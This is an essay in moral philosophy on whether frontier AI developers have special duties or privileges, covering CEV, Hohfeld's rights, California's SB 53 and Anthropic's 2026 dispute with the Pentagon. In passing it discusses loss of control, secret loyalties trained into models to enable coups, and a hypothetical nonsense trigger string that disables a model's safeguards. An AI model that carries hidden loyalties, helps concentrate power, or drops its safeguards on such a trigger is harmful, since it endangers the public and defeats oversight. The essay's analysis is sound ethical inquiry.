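# Do the developers of transformative AI have special moral obligations or privileges?

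## What does it mean to have a special obligation or a moral privilege?

A few companies are trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for good or ill. Philosophers and people who work on AI disagree about whether this gives the companies special obligations to everyone else, and whether it gives them moral privileges. A special obligation is a duty that some people have but not everyone does. A moral privilege is a permission to do something, or to have a say in something, that others generally lack.

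In a hypothetical case, a company is about to train its next AI system. Its scientists think the system could find cures for most major diseases, but they also think there is a one-in-ten chance that they will lose control of it and that it will kill everyone. A rival that the company considers careless is about three months behind. If you had a chemistry experiment in your kitchen that might cure cancer but had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone on your street, hardly anyone would say you may go ahead. Does the company have a permission that you lack? And must it do things that you need not do, such as telling the government what its tests found, letting inspectors in, or stopping?

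The case is close to reality. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. The same essay lists risks that include loss of control over AI systems and their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and adds that a commercial race to the bottom can make these risks worse. According to Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), developers who are competing to be first spend less on safety research, are less willing to accept delays while they install and test controls, and avoid any control method that uses computing power or reduces the system's performance. The rival in the story therefore increases the danger, while also giving the company its best reason to continue.

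### Who the developers are

A frontier developer builds the most capable AI systems of its time. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, followed by Meta and several Chinese companies. Leaders of this industry talk openly about catastrophe. Axios reports in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and that Elon Musk, whose companies also build AI, has put the risk as high as 20%. Paul Christiano, who has joined OpenAI's board, expects humans to "permanently lose control" of any superintelligence they build without better methods of alignment, which means making an AI pursue what people want it to. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI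 that builds its own successors with nobody able to check.

These percentages are guesses, and "really, really badly" need not mean extinction. Axios notes that inside a laboratory a figure like 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. This imprecision probably matters less than it seems to, because someone who believes there is a serious chance that their work will kill strangers owes a justification for doing it, whether they put that chance at 5% or 25%.

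*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. It argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their systems, and on whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. Amodei meant this as a reason for hope, but it also raises the moral stakes for developers, because they can get each of those choices culpably wrong.

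AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the state's law on frontier AI, defines a frontier developer as a person (legally, this includes a company) who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This threshold is a doubtful guide to which developers are at the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported a statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models used no more computing than that, and often considerably less. A reply pointed out that the statement covers only most of the year's models, so the strongest may well have exceeded the threshold, and one such model is enough to bring a company under the law. Still, a duty that depends on the amount of computing used can lapse when training becomes more efficient. If developers have a distinct moral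 position, it presumably comes from what their systems can do.

### What people mean by a right

Saying that a company has "a right to build" its next model could mean several things. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished four of these meanings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) sets out the definitions that most philosophers now use. The Californian law in AGORA's copy contains AI examples of three of the four.

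- One party has a claim that another do something if and only if the other has a duty to that party to do it. California has a claim of this kind on frontier developers. They must report a critical safety incident, for instance a loss of control over a model that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.
- A party has a privilege, which some writers call a liberty, to do something if and only if it has no duty not to do it. You have a privilege to pick up a shell on the beach. A developer that publishes its safety documents has a privilege to black out trade secrets in them.
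- A power is the ability to change someone's claims, duties or privileges. A ship's captain uses one in ordering a sailor to scrub the deck. Anthropic used one when it agreed to give outside evaluators the access that employees have: people who had a duty to keep out of its systems no longer had that duty.
- An immunity is protection from someone else's power. A developer cannot use a contract to stop its safety staff from warning the authorities about a catastrophic danger, so those employees have an immunity against that sort of gag.

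These examples are legal, but the same four relations exist in morality, where they are based on moral reasons instead of statutes.

The most troublesome mistake is to confuse a privilege with a claim. Suppose a developer has a moral privilege to train its next model, so that it wrongs nobody by doing so. It follows that nobody has a claim that it refrain, but not that anyone else has a duty to help, or even to stand aside. A chip maker may refuse to sell to it, and a legislature may pass a law that takes the privilege away. The developer needs a further argument to show that others must let it build the model.

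### Three privileges a developer might have

In discussions of AI, "privilege" usually means more than the absence of a duty. In that weaker sense, everyone has the privilege of picking up shells, because no one has a duty not to. The question is whether developers have something that other people lack, and there are at least three candidates for what that might be.

A developer might have a larger say over the outcome, so that its preferences count for more than other people's in deciding what the AI does to the world. The possible outcomes Bostrom and colleagues describe include machines that replace almost all human labour, lifespans that ageing no longer limits, and the settlement of space. In Hohfeld's terms, a larger say is mostly a power, since whoever has it decides what other people will own and which rules they will live under. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write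 about the dangers of AI, held that the programmers have no special moral privileges.

A developer might instead have a privilege in Hohfeld's strict sense, which is an exemption from a duty that everybody else has. The most relevant duty here is not to expose strangers to a deadly risk without asking them. Axios observes that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Some exemptions are acceptable. Ambulance drivers go through red lights, and the Californian law excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. In both cases, a public body decided who gets the exemption and can withdraw it, whereas a developer that claimed a moral exemption would be granting it to itself.

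A developer might also claim authority over other developers, meaning the power to put them under new duties, as the captain does with the sailor. Authority differs from the ability to stop somebody. A company that broke into a rival's data centre and wiped its model would stop the rival without having any authority over it, and would need an exemption from the rule against sabotage to be in the right. Amodei claims neither authority nor such an exemption in his proposal for slowing AI down. In his September essay, Anthropic commits itself to admitting outside evaluators and "calls on governments to require other frontier companies to match", which leaves the use of authority to the governments that have it.

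Someone can easily have one of these without the others. A licensed surgeon is exempt from the ordinary rule against cutting people open. But the patient normally has more say than the surgeon over whether the operation happens, because it requires the patient's consent, and the exemption doesn't let the surgeon order a rival out of the operating theatre. So an argument that developers deserve one of the three needs to be checked before it is used to support another.

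### General and special obligations

A general obligation, or in older language a natural duty, is one that everyone has towards everyone, such as the duty not to kill. Special obligations are harder to define, and philosophers disagree about which obligations count as special.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* treats rescue as a natural duty, not a special obligation. If a passer-by who can swim sees a child drowning, she has to help, while a man a mile away who knows nothing about it does not. Her place on the riverbank makes it possible for her to carry out the duty, but it doesn't explain why she has it, and anyone else in her position would have had it too. A promise, by contrast, creates a special obligation. If you promised a friend a lift to the airport, the promise is part of the reason you must turn up, and a stranger with a car and a free afternoon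 has no such obligation. Parents also have special obligations to their children, because these rest on a relationship that the neighbours do not have, even if the neighbours are richer and better with children.

On the encyclopedia's account, an obligation is special when it is owed to a limited group of people because of a relationship with them. Pettit and Goodin (1986), in *The Possibility of Special Duties*, focus instead on who bears the duty. They say that a special duty belongs to one agent alone, because of that agent's identity, ties to other people or past conduct.

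Drivers show why this second view suits AI better. Everybody must avoid injuring others through carelessness, but only drivers must keep their brakes in order, watch for cyclists and stop after a collision. They owe this to whoever happens to be on the road, and have no relationship with most of those people. Developers are in a similar position, except that they owe their duties to everyone alive. It seems sensible to use "special obligation" broadly, for any duty that falls on only some people because of what they did, promised, know or can do, which includes the rescuer's duty.

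The difference between the rescuer and the promisor still matters within that broad category, and we can test for it by asking whether someone else in the same position would have the same duty. If a developer has to warn the public only because it knows about a danger and can speak, then a government scientist or an investor who knows as much has to give the warning too. But if the developer has to warn people because it promised to, or because it made the dangerous thing, it cannot hand the duty to the scientist.

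### Extra duties do not bring extra rights

Special obligations do not always come with special privileges, so carrying the heaviest responsibility does not by itself give someone the right to decide. A trustee who manages a child's inheritance, for example, has to keep accounts, invest prudently and refuse to buy the family house for himself at a discount. His neighbours have none of these duties, but he has no more right than they do to spend the money on himself. He does have some powers they lack, such as signing the cheques, but he has them for the child's sake.

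Parents have both extra duties and real authority over their children. Someone who inherits a seat in a parliament has a larger say in the laws and may owe nothing extra in return. So whether developers owe more than others is a separate question from whether they may do more than others, and their position could resemble that of a trustee, a parent or an heir.

The one real connection between obligations and privileges is that a duty brings some permissions with it, because whatever someone must do has to be permissible for them to do. A lifeguard who has to save a swimmer may run past the sign that forbids running. A developer with a duty to prevent a catastrophe might gain permissions in the same way. Those permissions would extend only as far as the duty requires, and other people's claims would still limit them, just as the lifeguard may not push a second swimmer under to reach the first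 one faster.

### The firm, its leaders and its staff

"Developer" is best used to mean the firm. The firm owns the computers and signs the contracts, and its promises still bind it after the people who made them have left. Pettit and Goodin count "individuals or groups" among the bearers of special duties, and people treat companies as having such duties when they say that a company broke its word, though some doubt that a company can have moral duties.

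The people inside a firm have their own duties, which may differ from the firm's. The Californian law, in AGORA's copy, already treats the two differently. A large developer, one with annual revenues above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If it fails, it can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in that class. Officers and directors must receive, at least once a quarter, the warnings that safety staff have filed through an anonymous internal channel, except those that accuse them personally. The law protects safety staff from retaliation if they report a danger, but doesn't require them to report it.

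Moral blame may divide along similar lines, because it depends on what people knew and what they could have changed. A chief executive who has read the risk assessment and can delay a training run has little excuse in pointing to competitors. A director who gets those quarterly warnings cannot plead ignorance. An engineer who speeds up one part of the training process knows less, and the company could replace her within weeks, so she probably deserves a smaller share of the blame. She is not blameless just because she was doing her job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a concentration camp commandant, whose "obligations" in that role gave him no moral reason to carry them out.

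Employees can also disagree with their employer and act on it. Axios reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. An individual employee may owe it to others to stop contributing to the work, as Coxon did, or to tell the public what an insider believes about it, as Hubinger did, but neither act settles what Anthropic owes.

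A firm can also do wrong even when nobody in it has done much wrong. If fifty people each make a defensible decision to delay one small test by a week, the company could release a model that no one has properly checked. It would be unfair to blame any one of them for the whole result, but the firm would still owe the public a remedy, and its leaders would have to answer for running a company in which this could happen.

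## Does building the system entitle its makers to a larger say in the future?

Suppose a company builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and finds a reliable way to make it do what its programmers intend. Somebody still has to decide what it should do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky argued that the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else" in that decision.

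His own proposal starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. If you give him box A, you follow his decision but not his volition, which is what he would want if he knew the facts. Under coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, a superintelligence would work out what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, and it would act where those wishes agree. The strength of a wish would matter as well as the number of people who share it, so a firm preference held by 10% of humanity could block a weak and confused one held by 60%. The result would only be a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace or shut down.

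Nobody knows how to build such a system. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, warns that CEV is far too hard for a first attempt at superintelligence. But the moral argument behind CEV doesn't depend on the engineering, and it applies to any powerful AI whose makers could build their own preferences into it.

### The case against a larger vote

Programmers who write their own principles into a superintelligence will get some of them wrong, and they won't know which. Yudkowsky guessed that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, at least three would be mistaken. Leaving a principle out can also do harm. If programmers included safety but not liberty, the AI might protect people from every injury by never letting them do anything risky.

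Moral views also improve. Yudkowsky noted that many people alive when he wrote could remember black Americans having to ride at the back of the bus, and later generations will probably be just as shocked by something that seems normal today. Arbital gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to aim for glorious deaths in battle. If they had succeeded, everyone after them would have had to live with that goal.

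Giving the makers a larger say would also give everyone a motive to fight over who builds the system first. If the winner gets to set the rules, any government or company that dislikes the leader's values has a reason to race it, steal from it or bomb it. They would have less reason to fight if the system gave everyone the same weight no matter who built it.

The arguments from error and from moral progress show only that makers shouldn't fix today's opinions in place. A selfish programmer could avoid that by telling the AI to extrapolate his own volition alone. The AI would then correct his mistakes and keep up with his moral growth, but the rest of humanity would still have no say. The Arbital account acknowledges this gap and fills it by appealing to fairness and the danger of conflict.

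The danger of conflict doesn't fully justify equal votes either. A commenter on the Arbital page pointed out that equality would take away most of the influence that researchers, investors and regulators now have, and that these people are well placed to cause trouble. If you only wanted peace, you would give each person enough influence that they had nothing to gain by breaking the agreement, which would mean giving more to the powerful. You could reply that a superintelligence might make everyone so rich that nobody would bother to fight. The commenter accepted this for people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also care how the rest of the world lives, and those wishes will conflict however rich everyone becomes. So I think the case for equal votes has to rest mostly on fairness.

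### Advice for an enemy

Yudkowsky's test of fairness is to ask what advice you would give programmers whose values you abhor, and then to follow that advice yourself. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear that they might ruin the future of Islam. One of them asks what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew if he were building a superintelligence. He would ignore them if they told him to implement the Qur'an. They need advice that he has a reason to accept, and the best reason they can give him is that they would follow it too.

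In the story, they therefore advise the American not to trust his present opinions and to include the whole world in the extrapolation, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. Yudkowsky concluded that he should do the same.

The test also works with less extreme opponents. Suppose you think nobody should be allowed to own more than ten million dollars, and the company about to finish first belongs to a billionaire who thinks taxation is theft. You would want him not to build his theory of property into the system, to leave it open to correction, and to take account of people who disagree with him. He would want the same from you if you were about to finish first. Yudkowsky suggests a related trick, which is to delete the adviser's name from any advice before reading it. "Give the world to Dennis" then becomes "give the world to somebody", which is too vague for anyone to act on.

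The most serious problem with the test is that some people's moral judgment is better than others'. You could accept all this as good advice for terrorists and still decline to follow it, on the grounds that your judgment really is better than theirs. But the terrorists would say the same about themselves, and the test is meant for people who have no agreed way of finding out who is right. It shows that you couldn't justify a larger vote for yourself to the people who would have to live under it, though it doesn't show that everyone is equally wise.

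### An off switch but no steering wheel

Yudkowsky thought programmers had no duty to build whatever humanity wants. They could refuse to start, stop halfway, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. But they could not adjust a running CEV until it gave the answers they liked. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. In Hohfeld's terms, the makers keep a privilege to withhold their work but gain no power to set the conditions everyone else will live under. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares later described a similar ideal as leaving no fingerprints on the future.

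If the makers can use a veto repeatedly, however, they can steer the outcome. If they dislike the first result, they can change the method slightly, look at a second result, and carry on until they get one they like. Yudkowsky measured this influence in bits. Choosing among *n* equally likely outcomes exerts log₂ *n* bits of influence, which is the number of times you would have to halve the list to get down to one.

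| Outcomes to choose from | Bits of influence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | about 1.6 |
| 16 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | about 20 |

He thought the makers should have perhaps three tries, which gives them about 1.6 bits, and should be extremely reluctant to use sixteen. The Arbital account adds a practical reason to stop early. If a dozen attempts have visibly failed, the first one to pass probably still has flaws that nobody can see.

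Bits measure how finely someone has selected an outcome, not how much is at stake. A yes-or-no choice is one bit, but it could decide whether humanity survives. The formula also assumes that the outcomes are equally likely. If one of three outcomes was nearly certain anyway, a maker who chooses it has changed very little.

A veto can also have an effect without anyone using it. If a town council knows the mayor will reject any plan with a car park, it will stop proposing car parks. Arbital's version of CEV tries to prevent this by having the AI remove any worry about the veto from the imagined people whose wishes it extrapolates. Real people can't simply forget about a veto, so a company that is allowed to switch off something the world depends on will influence the world even if it never switches it off.

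### Choosing the method

The system's makers cannot avoid having some special influence, because someone has to choose the method for finding out what humanity wants. Yudkowsky admitted this ("The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision") but argued that small things always have large effects, and that a bird singing outside the programmers' window might also change the next billion years.

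I don't find the bird comparison very reassuring, because a bird has no idea what it is doing, whereas programmers can foresee some of the results of their choices. For instance, they have to decide whose wishes count. The Arbital account includes everyone now alive, even small children and tribes who have never heard of AI, because it would be unkind to ignore powerless people. But it leaves out the dead partly because they won't "rise from the grave and rebuke us", and animals partly because they can't withdraw their support. So it includes some powerless beings out of fairness but excludes others partly because they are powerless.

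The voting rule matters too. Thomas Cederborg found a problem with a procedure in which people bargain over the future and, if they can't agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else and the other 99% would all create the same heaven. If heaven is worth 1 to each of the 99% and hell is worth −100, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to them, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. They would therefore give up everything to avoid the lottery, and the 1% could take the entire future by threatening to let it go ahead. In a note on the Arbital page, someone signing as "EY" agrees that this is reason enough to reject the rule.

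Whoever chooses the rule therefore has real power, even if their intentions are good. One can still deny that they have special privileges, if this means that they should use that power for everyone's sake and not their own, as a trustee must.

### A right to profit and a right to rule

The makers might also argue that they have earned a larger say. They did the work and took the financial risk, and if the result is a cure for cancer, the world will owe them a great deal. Yudkowsky's phrase "a priori" is compatible with this argument, since someone who deserves no larger vote to begin with might still earn one.

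The best-known argument that work creates rights comes from the English philosopher John Locke. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that people own their labour, so if you pick apples from a wild tree that belongs to nobody, you mix your labour with them and they become yours. He added that you must leave "enough, and as good" for others. On this view, a company that builds an AI may well own it, sell access to it and keep the money.

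Locke argued that people come to own what they work on, but the developers haven't made other people's lives or the laws they live under. A shipyard that builds the only ferry to an island may charge for tickets, but that doesn't entitle it to choose the island's mayor. Locke also required that people leave enough, and as good, for others. Taking control of the whole future would fail that condition, because there is only one future. The system also depends on labour other than the developers', because language models learn from text that millions of other people wrote.

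Considering what developers deserve leads to a similar conclusion. People who do something wonderful deserve gratitude, fame and perhaps a lot of money. Alexander Fleming, Howard Florey and Ernst Chain received a Nobel Prize for penicillin, and hardly anyone thinks they should also have received extra votes. A reward should suit what somebody did, and authority over strangers does not suit skill in chemistry or in training neural networks.

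A large enough profit can give its owner the power to rule. If AI did nearly all the work in the economy, its owner might receive most of the world's income and could use it to buy newspapers, politicians and land. A right to profit would then need stricter limits, such as taxes and antitrust law, than an ordinary company's profits do. I think the makers can fairly claim a large reward, but not one so large that nobody could oppose them afterwards.

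### Wise makers and cruel majorities

Even if the makers are wiser than other people, John Stuart Mill's famous defence of unequal voting doesn't support giving a few hundred people at an AI company the deciding vote. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill argued that educated people should have more than one vote because their opinions on public matters were worth more. But he didn't want them to have so many votes that they could pass laws in their own interest, and he rejected wealth as a basis for extra votes.

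The makers also probably aren't especially wise about how people should live. They know far more than most people about how their systems fail, which is a good reason to listen to them on that subject. But people who thought that building superintelligence was too dangerous have mostly chosen other jobs, so those who remain probably underestimate the danger on average. Giving a larger say to a more distinguished group, such as Nobel laureates, wouldn't solve the problem, because brilliant scientists aren't necessarily kind or fair, and people with similar backgrounds tend to make the same mistakes.

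Yudkowsky replied differently, arguing that if we want the AI to follow wiser people, someone must define wisdom, and a programmer who does so is "taking over the world by proxy". CEV is already meant to estimate what everyone would want if they were wiser, so he saw no need to pick out a wise few. This is a good reply if the extrapolation works, but to someone who doubts that it can, the wise few still look like a safer choice.

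Yudkowsky worried more about a cruel majority. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote for a rule letting anyone with enough computing power create and torture conscious beings. The rule would not harm the people voting for it, so only the other 20% would object. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility", but he refused to write a bill of rights into the system because he thought that would amount to taking over the world. He relied instead on the Last Judge to reject such an outcome.

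The Arbital account replaces the judge with a longer procedure. The AI first works out what all living people would want. It then works out what the project's contributors would want, weighted by how much each contributed, and lets them accept or reject the first answer without editing it. If they reject it, the AI repeats the exercise after leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's interests if they had unchecked power. If the contributors reject this second answer too, the system shuts down.

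This veto gives the makers a larger say, since a contributor could help to block something that most of humanity wants. The justification is that nobody can demand that you build a machine you would regret having built. That seems right to me, at least where the machine would be used for torture. But the same veto would let the contributors block a majority that only wanted to tax them. Arbital instructs them to reject only outcomes that are too horrible to allow, so the case for the veto depends on whether they would follow that instruction.

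### Moral hazard

In writing about AI, moral hazard means the temptation of those who control a powerful system to use it for their own ends, whereas economists use the term for the carelessness of people whose losses are insured. This temptation makes the off switch harder to design. Looking at what the system is about to do could help its makers catch a disastrous bug, but it could also tempt them to change things they simply dislike, as the ancient Greeks would if they saw a future without glorious deaths in battle. One suggestion on the Arbital page is to let a single volunteer look and then answer only yes or no, perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that no other information gets out.

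Overseers could keep the makers in check, but they face temptations of their own. Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* recommends requiring both the programmers and their overseers to agree before the AI carries out a task. Neither side should have the practical ability to go ahead alone, even if the rules already forbid it. If the overseers could rebuild the technology in a month and have it obey only them, the programmers' refusal would do little to stop them.

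*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the worst case. Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed many helpers, such as soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the offices running, and a coup can collapse if enough of them refuse. AI that can do their jobs would remove this protection. The paper describes three ways such a coup could happen. A leader could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Insiders could train a secret loyalty into systems that an army or a government then adopts. Or a small group could keep the best AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone else.

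Their argument depends on AI becoming good enough to replace soldiers and officials, and no one has yet carried out a coup in this way. One executive or a few engineers with access to the training process might be enough, even if the makers as a group were not wicked, and a head of state could attempt the same thing. The authors recommended that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for secret loyalties, and share access to powerful systems so that no small group has exclusive use of them. A belief that makers are entitled to a larger say would make these precautions harder to defend, because plotters could claim they were only taking what they had earned.

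### Who decides what a model values

Developers already decide how their models respond to moral questions. Suppose a million people a day ask a chatbot whether to report a colleague for cheating on expenses. If the developer's training makes the chatbot slightly more likely to recommend reporting, and this changes the mind of one person in a hundred, the developer has affected 10,000 decisions a day. Nobody voted to give the developer this influence, and most of the people affected won't notice it.

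In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic sets out the values it wants its model, Claude, to have. It lists among the worst outcomes a global takeover by a group of people using AI, including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes a passage from the constitution that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic says Claude should likewise refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself."

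OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* that it did not want AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few". That October, it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including human agency. The models are supposed to serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. These commitments to spreading power are more general than the sentence in which Anthropic tells its model to refuse Anthropic itself.

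It is hard to say how much such a sentence is worth, because Anthropic wrote it, trains Claude to follow it, and can change it. Anthropic says its more detailed guidelines should never conflict with the constitution, which is some restraint. But in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi objects that the company does not explain who is in charge of amending the constitution. He also thinks it is much too early to make amendments difficult, because the document will need to change as people learn more. A critique on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argues that Anthropic borrows the language of public law for a corporate product over which it keeps ultimate authority.

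Anthropic asks Claude to give the highest priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, including the company's own legitimate decisions to shut it down or retrain it. So Claude may decline to help with a coup, but if Anthropic's leaders decided to train a new version that would help, Claude is not supposed to resist them unless the decision is illegitimate. This may be safer while nobody can be sure that a model's values are good. But it means Claude's refusal protects the public mainly against a rogue employee or a sudden temptation, and much less against a company that has planned its misconduct. To protect against planned misconduct, the public would need outside checks on the training itself.

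### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Developers also set terms of use, and in 2026 a dispute over two of Anthropic's terms became a public fight about who should set them. The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under a contract that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

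On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied two days later that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

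In the government's view, Anthropic was claiming a power that belongs to elected leaders. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and said that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of the armed forces. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a post that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (reported by Fox News in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute was more moderate. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that an army cannot plan properly when a supplier it relies on "reserves control over lawful military uses".

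The government's best evidence is a statement by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, about a negotiating meeting in December 2025. He stated that Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack can hardly wait for the company's reply.

Anthropic believed it was refusing to sell something, not trying to run the military. Amodei wrote that the department makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to particular operations. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

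These two limits don't have quite the same justification. A maker that warns its product isn't reliable enough to kill people with is using knowledge the buyer may lack, much as an aircraft manufacturer might when refusing to certify a plane for landing on ice. The limit on surveillance rests partly on a similar worry, that Claude might collect more information than its users intended, but also on a political judgment that the law is out of date. A private company has no special authority to make that judgment for the country, though it may act on it when deciding what to sell.

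A company uses the off switch when it declines a contract and lets the customer go elsewhere, and the steering wheel when it stays in the contract and decides case by case which operations may go ahead. By this standard, Anthropic's two written limits look much more like refusal. The real-time phone call, if it would have worked as Michael described, looks more like steering, but the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

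The number of other suppliers also matters. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many others who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, OpenAI later amended that agreement and claimed it ruled out domestic surveillance, though sceptics thought the wording too vague to do so. As long as the customer can go elsewhere, one company's refusal has very little effect on what the customer can get. If only one company could supply an AI that an army needed to defend itself, a refusal would have almost the same effect as an order, and the government's complaint would be much stronger.

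The courts have disagreed about the government's response. On 27 August, District Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier, so the ruling gave Anthropic no right to the contract. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law. The majority, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk to national security. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October and the matter was still open in November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case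 Next?* (2026), expects the full court to grant a rehearing.

At a hearing reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, two appeals judges raised a worry that goes beyond this dispute. Judge Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted. Judge Henderson, who later dissented, saw no sign of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". In the other case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. But a developer that had trained a secret loyalty into a model wouldn't need access to it later. A government that fears this from Anthropic has the same reason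 to fear it from OpenAI, Google or any other supplier, and citizens have a similar reason to fear a government that trains its own models in secret.

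## Why might developers owe more than other people do?

A company can have larger duties than everyone else even if it has no claim to a larger say over the future. Most people who think about powerful AI agree that somebody ought to make it safe, but it is easy to agree on that without saying who. David Miller, a political philosopher at Oxford, described the same problem with global warming in *Global Justice and Climate Change* (2008). He warned that if the duty falls on human beings collectively, nobody in particular has a definite obligation, and each of us can pass it on to somebody else.

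In *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, Miller (2007) compared this with a man collapsing in the street. Researchers have found that the more people are nearby, the less likely any of them is to help, so the man has a better chance with one passer-by than with six. A policeman could solve the problem by telling particular people what to do. Otherwise, the bystanders need a shared norm about who should go first.

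Miller's 2001 article "Distributing Responsibilities" looks for such norms by asking who has remedial responsibility for a bad situation, meaning a special obligation to put it right that people in general do not share equally. Someone acquires this obligation through a connection with the victims or their situation. A later version of the theory lists six connections: having caused the harm, being to blame for it, being answerable for the results of one's choices even without blame, having gained from it, being able to help, and belonging to the same community as the victims. The list omits knowledge and promises, which clearly matter for AI developers. Community matters less here because everyone is at risk.

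No AI has yet killed millions, but people who live with a danger that nobody is controlling are already in a bad enough situation for Miller's theory to apply. He mostly had in mind people who are already starving or homeless, but he asked the same question about climate change, where much of the harm is still to come.

### One flaw, three finders

Suppose a lab with twelve employees invents a cheaper way to train language models and gives it away. A rich lab uses the method to build a model that two hundred million people now talk to. But a certain string of nonsense words disables the safeguards in any model trained this way, so that it will help a stranger design a virus. Both labs and an academic who works for neither notice the flaw in the same week, but only the academic has worked out why it happens.

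Fixing it would require retraining the big model, which would cost $40 million. The small lab has $3 million in the bank. When it released the method, the lab promised to repair any serious flaw within thirty days.

### Making the danger

Whoever makes a mess should clean it up. Miller thinks this "polluter pays" principle is sound in ordinary cases, partly because it discourages pollution and partly because people are responsible for their effects on the world, good or bad. The duty is to remove the danger, or to compensate the victims if it is too late for that. This duty applies to the small lab, which invented the method, and to the rich lab, which brought it to two hundred million people, but not to the academic, who made nothing.

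The labs needn't have done anything wrong to have this duty. Adams (2014) argues that people can be responsible without fault for bad outcomes, mainly because it is often right to risk an outcome that it would be wrong to choose. Say a farmer burns off a field on a still day, with hoses ready, and a freak wind carries the fire to the neighbour's barn. The farmer was careful, but still owes the neighbour more than a man living up the road does. So the small lab can't get out of its duty by proving that it tested the method properly. (Whether a developer may run such a risk with other people's lives in the first place is another matter.)

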